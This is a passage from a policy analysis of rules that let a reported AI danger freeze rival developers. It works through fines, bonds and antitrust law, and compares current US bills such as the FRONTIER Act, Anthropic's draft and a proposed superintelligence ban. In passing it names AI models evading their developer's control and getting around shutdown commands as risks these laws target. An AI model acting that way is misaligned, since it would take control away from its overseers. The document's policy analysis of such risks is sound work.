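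In 2003 people associated with SawStop petitioned the CPSC to require such protection on all table saws. The rule the agency eventually proposed required a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe, standing in for a finger, that approached the spinning blade at one metre per second. The rule did not name SawStop's technology, and any manufacturer could meet the standard in its own way.

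Bosch developed a rival system, but SawStop complained in 2015 that it infringed SawStop's patents. In January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling the saws. The CPSC formally proposed its standard less than four months later. Bosch and SawStop eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed sales, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*. Felder, another manufacturer, had a system that worked without touching the finger, but only on industrial saws costing $15,000 or more.

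The CPSC revised its proposal in 2023 and estimated that it would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year and bring net benefits of at least $1.28 billion. The commissioners voted three to one to publish it. According to a statement in the CPSC's minutes, Peter Feldman objected that too many basic questions remained open and wrote to the patent holders for information.

In February 2024 SawStop promised to open one important patent to the public once a mandatory rule took effect, as Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024) reported. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* replied that SawStop held many other patents that a competitor might infringe and had consistently declined to license them. It added that in May 2024 SawStop had sued Felder, whose system the CPSC had cited as an alternative.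 The institute represents SawStop's rivals, who also wanted to avoid the expense of a new rule, but the lawsuit made the institute's warning more believable.

In August 2025 the CPSC, under new leadership, dropped the proposal. Its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) criticized rules that reduce competition or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. The statement covered several unrelated proposals, so it doesn't show how much SawStop's patents influenced the decision. The Federal Register (2025) recorded the formal withdrawal on 29 September, more than 22 years after the petition.

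SawStop's case shows that a neutral performance standard may not be enough, because a rule can formally allow every method while one company's patents block the affordable ones. The dispute also gave opponents a good argument against a rule that would probably have saved thousands of fingers. They would have lost that argument if SawStop had offered all the necessary patents on fixed terms at the start, though manufacturers could still have objected to the cost of adding the mechanism to saws that sell for as little as $129.

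An AI trigger could settle this in advance. A developer that reports a danger and already has a fix would have to offer the fix to every frozen rival on published terms before the full freeze began. The fix might be a filter for dangerous requests, the examples used to train it, or a secure design for test systems. Some of this material could help an attacker, so the official tester could pass it on confidentially. The statute should also state that sharing a fix does not break antitrust law, since Felstead found that legal uncertainty already discourages AI companies from working together on safety.

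Sharing need not be free, and a company that expects to give its work away may do less of it. SawStop argued, in a statement quoted by Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*, that it invests heavily in safety and that its patents have real value. An official could set a fee that covers the cost of the research plus a reasonable profit. Because a rival would pay this fee whether or not a freeze was in force, the reporter would earn money from solving the problem but not from prolonging it.

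A reluctant leader could still hand over a fix that is late, incomplete or useless on other companies' models. Rivals might then install it and still fail the exit test, or wait weeks for technical help. The tester should try the fix on at least one rival's model before the freeze begins. If it doesn't work there, rivals should be able to pass with a different safeguard. If the reporter is withholding what rivals need, their freeze should end, while the restrictions on the reporter's own model continue.

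## Setting penalties for overstated reports

The terms of a freeze can reduce the leading company's profit from it, but officials can only estimate that profit roughly, so a false report might still be profitable. Any rule that lets a report trigger a freeze therefore needs a penalty for overstated reports. The penalty has to be large enough to deter companies from lying, but not so large that honest companies are afraid to report.

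### How large the fine has to be

Suppose a false report earns the leader an amount G if officials believe it. If they discover the falsehood before the freeze begins, the leader gains nothing and pays a fine F. If p is the chance that they discover it, a false report earns on average

(1 − p) × G − p × F

The leader loses money on average, and so has no financial reason to lie, when

p > G / (G + F)

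In the worked example, a six-month training freeze was worth $700 million to Alder. With a fine of $1 million, officials would have to catch more than 99.8% of false reports to make lying unprofitable, which no regulator could manage. Raising the fine to $700 million would lower that threshold to half.

The formula assumes that officials discover the overstatement before the freeze ends. If they discover it later, Alder has already earned its $700 million and keeps it, so the fine must exceed G / p. With an even chance of discovery, it must exceed $1.4 billion. Late discovery is common, judging by the eight years between Reckitt's petition over Suboxone and the guilty plea.

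A fixed fine will also become too small as AI companies grow. A legislature could instead set the fine as a multiple of the reporter's estimated gain, with a higher multiple for lies that are harder to detect.

Executives may fear prison more than a fine that shareholders pay. Shaun Thaxter, Indivior's former chief executive, received a six-month sentence in 2020 over the false Suboxone data sent to Massachusetts.

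### What the state fines cover

California and New York already prohibit some false statements about AI risk. The prohibition covers every developer of a frontier model, but only large developers can be fined in either state. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. In both states the attorney general has to bring the case, and the New York State Senate's text expressly gives nobody else a right to sue under the act. A follower that lost half a year to a false report could not use either law to recover its losses.

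California's maximum was originally going to be $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. That would have made little difference to Alder, because officials would still have had to catch 98.6% of false reports. A prosecutor might count each false statement as a separate violation, but it would take 700 violations in California to match Alder's gain.

The fines also don't cover several ways Alder could misuse a report. The table applies the wording of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which New York's law closely follows.

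| What Alder reports | Could the state fine it? |
|---|---|
| Its model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent, which Alder knows is false | Yes |
| The same false claim, which Alder believes after a careless test | Probably |
| The same claim, but true and three months late | Not for a false statement |
| Birch's model is just as dangerous, which Alder knows is false | No, because the claim is about another company's model |
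| An inflated hacking score, at a level too low to threaten a catastrophe | Probably not |
| It "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability | Only if Alder had in fact ruled it out |

The carelessness test is a problem for Alder because the good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements, so a state can fine a developer who was sincere but careless. This matters little while the maximum fine is $1 million, but a legislature that copied the wording and raised the maximum to $700 million would put honest developers at serious risk.

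### Why a heavy fine can silence an honest company

Suppose Birch's testers see signs that its model can help people make a nerve agent. Birch gains nothing from a freeze. If the danger is real, reporting it will save Birch $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If the danger turns out not to exist, Birch will have to pay the fine, because it hides nothing and the regulator is bound to learn of the mistake.

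If q is Birch's own estimate of the chance that the danger is real, and V is what it saves by reporting a real one, then reporting makes financial sense only when

q > F / (F + V)

With a $700 million fine, Birch would have to be 87.5% sure of the danger before it was better off reporting it. If it were 80% sure, it would do better to stay silent, even though there would be a four in five chance that the public was in danger. The table shows how the same fine affects Alder, which is lying, and Birch, which is honest.

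| Fine | Share of lies officials must catch to deter Alder | How sure Birch must be before reporting |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.9% | 1% |
| $100 million | 87.5% | 50% |
| $700 million | 50% | 87.5% |
| $2.1 billion | 25% | 95% |

A real company would also consider what is right and what its staff would think of it, so Birch might report anyway. But a safety team that wants to report would have a harder time convincing the company's lawyers.

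### Punishing lies without punishing mistakes

One solution is to fine a company only if it knew that its report was false or did not care whether it was true (recklessness). If the rule covered only known falsehoods, a company could avoid liability by never checking its reports.

This standard lets some liars go unpunished, because a regulator has to prove what the company was thinking. But it protects honest companies much better than a rule that fines every false report officials discover. Suppose officials discover 80% of false reports before any freeze begins. Under the simpler rule, a fine of $175 million would be enough to deter Alder, and Birch would report only if it was at least 64% sure. If officials instead had to prove knowledge or recklessness, and could do so for only 40% of Alder's false reports, the fine would have to double to $350 million. If courts wrongly punished 5%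 of honest mistakes, Birch would face an average fine of only $17.5 million when it was wrong, and would report if it was at least 15% sure. Courts would have to punish half of all honest mistakes before Birch was as badly off as under the simpler rule.

A legislature could also protect from penalties any reporter that hands over all its evidence. If Alder submits the logs showing that its staff switched off the intrusion alarms, a tester will quickly see how weak the result is, even if Alder's summary exaggerates it. Alder would lose the protection if it left out a log. Officials would need to establish only whether the file was complete, not anyone's state of mind.

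Protecting companies from penalties if they give the regulator their test logs leaves some gaps. Staff might never record an embarrassing test, or might bury it in a million pages of other results. A statute could require a short index that lists every relevant test with its date and conditions, and protect employees who point out omissions. The company's protection from penalties should cover its report to the regulator but not a press release that leaves out the same facts, because customers and investors won't see the logs.

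A bond targets the profit from a mistaken report, whether or not anyone is to blame. In American federal courts, a company that wants a preliminary injunction (an order that stops an opponent's conduct before trial) must normally put up security under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. If the opponent turns out to have had the right to carry on, it can claim its losses from the security without proving that anyone lied. In 2006 a judge required the makers of the blood thinner Plavix to post $400 million while he barred the generic drug company Apotex from selling its copy. The makers eventually won, so Apotex could not collect.

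An AI developer that wants a provisional hold on its rivals could post a similar bond and get it back if testers confirm the report. A 14-day hold is worth about $54 million to Alder. With a bond of that size, Alder would only break even on an unconfirmed report, whether it lied or made an honest mistake. Birch, which doesn't profit from a hold, would lose $54 million if it made a mistake. The bond should therefore depend on what the reporter stands to gain, even if it then covers only part of the frozen rivals' losses. A public fund could pay the rest.

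A leading developer could also avoid posting a bond by filing a report that doesn't request a hold, then lobbying the regulator to impose one. Rule 65(c) exempts the federal government from posting security, and an AI regulator that started a hold on its own initiative presumably wouldn't post a bond either. A statute could prevent this tactic by making the reporter repay its estimated gain whenever a hold lapses, no matter who asked for the hold. The statute should also let developers report a danger in their own models without a bond if they ask for no restriction on anyone else.

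A bond can be combined with a fine, because the bond takes back the profit from a mistaken report but a fine is still necessary for lies that fool the testers.

### Suing over a false report in the United States

American antitrust law looks like a stronger deterrent than a state fine because a company that wins a case can collect three times its losses. If a false report cost Birch $500 million, Alder could owe $1.5 billion. Alder would keep the $700 million it had gained from the freeze, so lying would be unprofitable if Birch had at least a 47% chance of winning. But Alder could defend itself by arguing that it was merely petitioning the government.

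The Supreme Court created this defence in *Noerr* (1961). Railroads had hired a publicity firm to turn Pennsylvanians against the trucking industry, often through groups that looked independent. The governor then vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. The Court ruled that antitrust law does not forbid companies from seeking government action, even if they use deceptive publicity and hope to hurt a competitor. In *Pennington* (1965), the coal-mining case that helped inspire the theory of raising rivals' costs, the Court extended the rule to lobbying executive officials. Lawyers now call the rule Noerr-Pennington immunity.

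The immunity doesn't cover a "sham". Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Professional Real Estate Investors*, a lawsuit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and the company filing it is using the legal process itself, rather than the outcome, to hurt a competitor. An accurate report that Alder holds back until just before Birch's launch would almost certainly keep its immunity. A false report also fits the exception badly, because Alder wants the freeze and not just the nuisance of an investigation.

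Birch would do better to argue that the immunity does not protect deliberate lies. The Supreme Court said in 1972 that misrepresentations tolerated in politics are not protected in proceedings before a court or an agency acting like one. But in 1993 it expressly left open how far fraud removes the immunity, and lower courts disagree. In 1995 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to protect deliberate misrepresentation. In 1999 the appeals court in Philadelphia applied a narrower rule in *Cheminor*, a dispute over imported ibuprofen. It set aside the allegedly false facts and asked whether the petition still had a reasonable basis. Under that rule, a developer that added two invented results to a sound one might keep its immunity.

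The FTC took a useful middle position in a 2004 case against the oil company Unocal. It alleged that Unocal had told Californian officials that others could freely use its research on cleaner petrol, while it was seeking patents on the results. The state then adopted standards that overlapped with those patents. The FTC ruled that a company could lose its immunity if it deliberately lied, outside the political arena, about a checkable fact that was central to the decision. A false test log in a threshold report would fit this description much better than a pessimistic forecast about AI.

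A developer's legal protection may also depend on how its report triggers a freeze. In 2002 a federal judge in New York ruled that Bristol-Myers Squibb was not petitioning the government when it listed a patent on the anxiety drug BuSpar with the FDA, because the agency simply recorded what the company submitted. The listing could automatically delay generics. By the same reasoning, a developer might have less protection if its report froze rivals automatically than if an official first made a decision. A report sent to rivals or a private auditor would also be harder to defend as petitioning, as the steel-conduit makers found in *Allied Tube*.

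With the law this unsettled, a legislature should write the penalty into the trigger. The constitutional right to petition would not prevent it from punishing deliberate lies. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a libel suit over letters a man had sent to Ronald Reagan, ruling that the right to petition gives no absolute protection. A penalty limited to knowing or reckless falsehood should therefore be fairly safe from a challenge under that right.

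### Misleading an authority in Europe

European law is more favourable to the victim of a misleading report and has no equally broad immunity for petitioning. In the leading case, AstraZeneca gave several national patent offices misleading information about when its ulcer medicine Losec first received approval, which helped it obtain longer protection than it was entitled to in some countries. It also withdrew its approvals for Losec capsules in Denmark, Norway and Sweden and sold tablets instead. This made it harder for generic companies to get their capsules approved, since they needed to rely on Losec's approval.

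The Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that both were abuses of a dominant position, and AstraZeneca had to pay €52.5 million. The judges did not require proof of bad faith, although evidence of the company's intentions could count. They also said that an ordinary mistake in an application isn't automatically an abuse, but AstraZeneca had been far from open with the patent offices about how it was interpreting the rules.

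For an AI developer, the capsule withdrawal in the case may matter as much as the false dates. A company can break European law by withdrawing its own product if the withdrawal serves to keep rivals out and lacks adequate justification. A leading developer that withdrew an old model to trigger a freeze, with a replacement ready, would have to consider that risk.

In October 2024 the European Commission fined the drug company Teva €462.6 million over Copaxone, a medicine for multiple sclerosis. The case concerned Teva's use of patents and a campaign aimed at doctors and at national officials who decide on prices and reimbursement. According to the Commission, Teva used the campaign to spread misleading doubts about the safety and effectiveness of a rival medicine that health authorities had already approved. Teva said it would appeal. If Alder claimed without any basis that "Birch's model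 is just as dangerous", the claim could be an abuse in Europe, although the Californian and New York laws don't cover it.

Both decisions apply only to dominant companies, and an AI developer can have the best model without dominating a market. If two companies agree to mislead, as Italy's authorities found in the Avastin case, neither has to be dominant. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If Alder's turnover were $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $500 million, and officials would have to catch 58% of false reports in time. That is a realistic target, but cases are slow. The Commission fined AstraZeneca in 2005 for conduct that began in 1993.

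### Private agreements to pause

Developers could also agree among themselves to stop work, without a regulator. This carries a different legal risk, because American courts might rule that the agreement illegally limits output even if the report that prompted it was accurate.

Felstead explains why companies can't rely on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A court might be more lenient about a monitored pause that prevents a catastrophe, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

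If each developer pauses on its own, there is no agreement to challenge in court, but each has to trust the others. A written commitment, inspections and penalties for cheating would solve that problem, but they would also give a plaintiff strong evidence of an illegal agreement. An existing law that is more lenient toward joint research doesn't help because it excludes agreements that restrict output, as Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

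The consumers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 made much the same distinction. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

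A statutory freeze avoids most of this antitrust risk because obeying a law isn't an agreement, and Noerr-Pennington immunity generally lets developers lobby together for such a law. They could still break antitrust law during the freeze, for example by agreeing on prices or privately agreeing to extend the freeze by a month.

### What an antitrust exemption would change

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, provided they first notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. Its Senate sponsors are the Democrat Adam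 Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks.

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, a Just Security article by writers whose institute supports the bill and advised its sponsors, argues that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. In an antitrust case, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, with at most an insubstantial part of their conduct serving another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a pause if the companies failed to prove this, or if the pause was likely to make AI more dangerous overall.

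The requirement to prove a single purpose would deter a cynical leading company, but it might also deter a sincere one. A company that fears a catastrophe and is also pleased to keep its lead would have to persuade a court that the second motive hardly mattered, so its lawyers might well advise against joining a pause.

The bill is weaker on confirmation and duration. Companies could pause after notifying the Justice Department, without waiting for its approval or for a tester to reproduce the finding, and the bill sets no time limit on a pause. The Justice Department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers and smaller developers might not learn why new models had stopped appearing. If the companies proved their purpose, the attorney general could not block the pause merely because it harmed customers far more than the risk justified.

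No company would have to join an agreement to pause, but the bill doesn't clearly limit such agreements to the participants' own models. It rules out boycotts in the part about sharing information, but not in the part about delays. Two large cloud providers might argue that they could jointly refuse computing power to a third developer whose model they considered dangerous. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exemption to restrictions that companies place on themselves. It should also add an expiry date, and require an outside tester to confirm the danger if a pause lasts more than a few weeks.

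Senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but the idea met more resistance after Amodei's essay. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

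Most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted the government to explain what the existing law allows. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. If companies abused such guidance, the government could correct it more quickly than it could a statute. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs, such as the consumers who sued in September, so it would protect companies less than the bill would.

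*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that a state government can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, but if private companies restrict competition, the state must clearly authorise and actively supervise them. In 2015 the Court denied this antitrust protection to North Carolina's dental board, which had told cheaper, non-dentist teeth whiteners to stop work. Practising dentists controlled the board, and the state had not supervised them. A state that wanted to authorise an AI pause would therefore need officials who could examine the evidence independently and overrule the companies.

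## Testing complete designs and current proposals

Confirmation, scope, duration and penalties affect one another, so anyone drafting a trigger should test the complete rule before it becomes law. They can do this on paper by working out what the leading developer would earn by inventing a danger, by reporting a real one and by hiding a real one. The rule should meet two conditions, though many designs meet only one: inventing a danger should earn the developer less than filing no report, and reporting a real danger should leave it better off than hiding it.

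### Five designs compared

Alder and Birch, the invented leader and follower, can serve once more. Alder earns $400 million a month while it is ahead and $200 million a month once Birch catches up, which takes Birch six months of training. A six-month halt to Alder's own training costs it $500 million in lost progress. The comparison needs some further assumptions:

- Every full freeze lasts six months and stops training. Current models stay on sale, except in the design that withdraws the reported one. Alder then earns $200 million a month from an older model.
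- Hiding a real danger costs Alder $100 million on average in lawsuits and lost customers, the figure used earlier for Birch. Nobody else discovers the danger during the year.
- Testers judge correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They take part only in the provisional hold and in the freeze on developers that fail the same test.
- The provisional hold stops everyone's training for one month. If testers confirm the report, that month counts as the first of the six.
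- Where the freeze covers only developers that fail the test, Alder's own report is enough to freeze Alder. Testers examine Birch's model once, after three months, when it has just acquired the capability if the danger is real.
- Under the catch-up allowance, Birch already has the safeguards it needs and loses no time.
- Nobody pays a fine or posts a bond.

The table shows Alder's gain or loss over 12 months, in millions of dollars, compared with a year in which there is no danger and no report.

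| Design | False report | True report | Silence about a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic industry-wide freeze | +700 | +700 | −100 |
| Automatic freeze, reported model withdrawn | −500 | −500 | −100 |
| One-month hold, then a freeze if testers confirm | +175 | +642 | −100 |
| Freeze only on developers that fail the same test | −440 | +40 | −100 |
| Freeze with a catch-up allowance | −500 | −500 | −100 |

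The automatic freeze gives an honest leader a strong reason to report, but it pays just as much for a lie.

Withdrawing the reported model and letting followers catch up both stop false reports, but only by making silence more profitable than reporting. Reporting under either design costs Alder $500 million whether the danger is real or invented, so Alder would save $400 million by hiding a real one. A fine for concealment could correct this, but if officials would discover only one concealed danger in four, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion. For the catch-up allowance, a shorter freeze is a cheaper remedy because Alder loses less progress. If the freeze lasted no more than about five weeks, reporting would cost Alder less than silence.

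Under a provisional hold, nine in ten false reports would earn Alder only the value of the one-month delay, about $117 million. The tenth would fool the testers and earn the full $700 million, so the average gain from lying would be $175 million. If Alder had to post a $117 million bond and forfeit it when testers didn't confirm its report, the average gain would fall to $70 million. If officials could later prove 40% of the lies, a fine of more than $175 million would eliminate that remaining gain. Under the automatic freeze, eliminating the gain would take a fine of more than $1.75 billion at the same rate of proof.

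The freeze on developers that fail the same test is the only one of the five to pass both tests unaided, but its success depends on how close Birch's model is to having the capability. If the model already had it and testers examined the model on the first day, a true report would earn Alder $580 million. If the model would not acquire it during the freeze, a true report would cost Alder $440 million, and Alder would again do better by staying silent.

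### Combining the parts and changing the numbers

A drafter can combine the hold with the narrower freeze. In this version, everyone stops training for a month, Alder posts the $117 million bond, and the freeze then continues only for developers whose models show the capability. As before, testers examine Birch after it has done three months of training. A false report now costs Alder $26 million on average, a true one earns it $54 million, and silence about a real danger still costs it $100 million. All three results give Alder the right incentive without any fine, although the first two are so close to zero that a modest error could reverse them.

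The next step is therefore to change the numbers until the design fails. For example, Alder's staff might keep using an unreleased model for research during the freeze, which would cut its lost progress from $500 million to $200 million. A false report would then earn Alder $49 million, because the bond would be too small. If Birch were far from acquiring the capability, a true report would cost Alder $234 million, $134 million more than staying silent would. So an official should base the bond on a high estimate of the leader's gain, and the statute should punish concealment as well as exaggeration.

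The drafters should also give the text to people who didn't write it and ask them to make money from it. Someone playing Alder would soon notice that it could accuse Birch instead of reporting on its own model. A six-month freeze that stopped only Birch would be worth $1.2 billion to Alder, far more than an industry-wide freeze, because Alder would lose no progress. A rule that restricts one developer at a time removes the danger of an industry-wide freeze but makes accusations against rivals more valuable.

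### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) restricts one developer at a time. Its sponsors are three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

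Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

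The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of that model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. In each order, the Secretary would have to name the developer and the models, explain the source of the risk and state what would end the restrictions. To freeze the whole industry, the Secretary would need grounds for an order against each developer.

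The bill has weaker requirements for confirming a reported danger. The Secretary could act without a referral from a verifier and over the objections of the Under Secretary. A provisional order would need no technical assessment, and a final order would need one only if the Commerce Department had already published relevant testing methods. If it hadn't, the Secretary, a political appointee, could restrict a model for months without anyone repeating the test.

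In the worked example, a 45-day order that stopped both the training and the sale of Alder's best model would cost Alder about $425 million, so Alder would have a reason not to report dangers in it. Outside verifiers' duty to refer dangers partly offsets this, since Alder couldn't lawfully stop them. A 45-day halt to Birch's training would earn Alder $300 million, and $900 million if a 90-day final order followed. Alder could accuse Birch directly, because anyone may send the Under Secretary a report of an incident.

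Birch would have some protection. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Commerce Department would have to rule within another 30, show Birch the information behind the order and bear the burden of proof. The Secretary also couldn't issue a second provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, which would prevent Alder from keeping Birch frozen with repeated similar complaints. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds, so a wrongly accused developer could be frozen for up to 45 days without court review.

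Four points in the text need more work:

- The ban on knowingly false statements in the section on developers' reports covers only the public report that accompanies a new model. It doesn't cover the confidential risk summaries or incident reports that officials would rely on in an emergency. A general federal law against lying to the government would still apply, but a clear penalty in the bill would be better.
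- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". In June, Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 was that other AI models could find the same vulnerabilities. The definition also refers to help that is "not publicly available", so Anthropic could have argued the point either way.
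- Unless it says otherwise, an order would extend to later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. Many developers could learn from the same outputs. Yet the order would bind only the named developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it is unclear what would happen to an independent follower.
- The bill would make its own procedure what the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would block the use of export controls as in June, unless officials gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

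### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

Anthropic (2026) proposed in its June *Advanced AI Framework* that large developers test their models for four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developers would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models would publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

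The framework lets legislators choose which powers to give a government agency. The agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. Violations could include missing reports, a poorly qualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. One option would prevent the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, and another would require it to go to court. Under any of these options, a leader's report about itself wouldn't freeze Birch, because the agency could act against Birch only if Birch had committed a violation.

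Another safeguard would be to hold all equally capable models to the same standards. This would protect Birch from an official who favoured Alder. It could also help Alder, which might argue that a restriction on its model must apply to Birch's equally capable one. The drafters should say that equal treatment means applying the same test to each model, not reaching the same result.

Anthropic also proposed a remedy for "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the least demanding evaluator it can find. The government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. This would work well for threshold reports, since neither Alder nor Birch could choose a friendly evaluator.

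The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to members of Congress left this out. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the bill, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

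*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would give no special weight to its opinion or the evaluator's. The judge would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available.

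Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high" that the power is never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and rejects it. Cimino had compared an emergency under the bill to urgent workplace or chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so officials must be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. This argument is strong for a model already in public use, where hours may matter, but much weaker for a rival's unfinished training run.

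A leader would find it hard to freeze a rival under this draft, because the Commerce Department would have to prove its case against the rival's model in court. The draft is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic wants a way to freeze its competitors. It fits better with a company that lost its best models for weeks in June and wants to make a repeat harder. But such a rule also benefits a leader when the dangerous model is its own. Cimino said the draft would not replace export controls, so officials could still use them as they did in June.

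Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino promised clearer limits on when the bill would override state law, including room for states to set standards for evaluators. He offered to discuss the court's role and the size of the risk further.

### Review before release and a ban on superintelligence

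Other proposals would not depend on a threshold report. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, favours a review of models before release. In January he said he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Amodei has compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

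Anyone writing such a rule has to decide who reviews a model, how long the review takes and what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. A one-month review that delayed Birch's launch would be worth $200 million to Alder if Alder had nothing of its own to launch that month. If the law blocked a model until the reviewer had finished, Alder could prolong the review by filing repeated objections. But an understaffed reviewer could let a dangerous model through if the law cleared models automatically at the deadline. A sensible compromise would let the reviewer extend the deadline once, if it gave reasons based on its own test results.

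Review before release has a big advantage over a freeze that follows a report, because every new model goes through it and the leader can't choose when it happens. But it doesn't cover a danger that begins during training or internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Congressman Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a bill on 3 September that would go much further. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they define superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Their definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. MeriTalk adds that the ban would cover dangerous abilities such as getting around a shutdown command. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill,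 according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had established safety rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. No developer could start this pause by reporting a danger, which removes the incentive to invent one. But if current models stayed on sale, each month of the pause would still be worth about $117 million to Alder in the worked example. Alder could therefore gain by slowing and complicating the regulator's work, for instance by disputing every draft rule. A deadline for the first rules, with a simple temporary standard if the regulator missed it, would limit the gain from delay.

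The definition could also discourage honest reports. If Alder reported that its best model could match people at most kinds of mental work, it might be admitting that the model was illegal. A developer in that position would be tempted to test less or understate the results. The bill would need strong outside testing to find capabilities that developers had not tested for or had understated.

| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
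|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers and independent evaluators | Evaluators, within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk | Developers and, for the largest ones, licensed verifiers | The pause needs no report |
| Who confirms | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | A federal judge | The Secretary of Commerce, with a hearing on request | Congress, by passing the law; later a new regulator |
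| Who is restricted | The developer in violation | The developer of the dangerous model | The named developer and models | Everyone developing advanced AI |
| What ends it | Correcting the violation, or a court's decision | A court's decision | Expiry after 45 or 90 days, or meeting the stated conditions | For the pause, working safety rules; the ban is permanent |

### Do such rules favour the companies that already comply?

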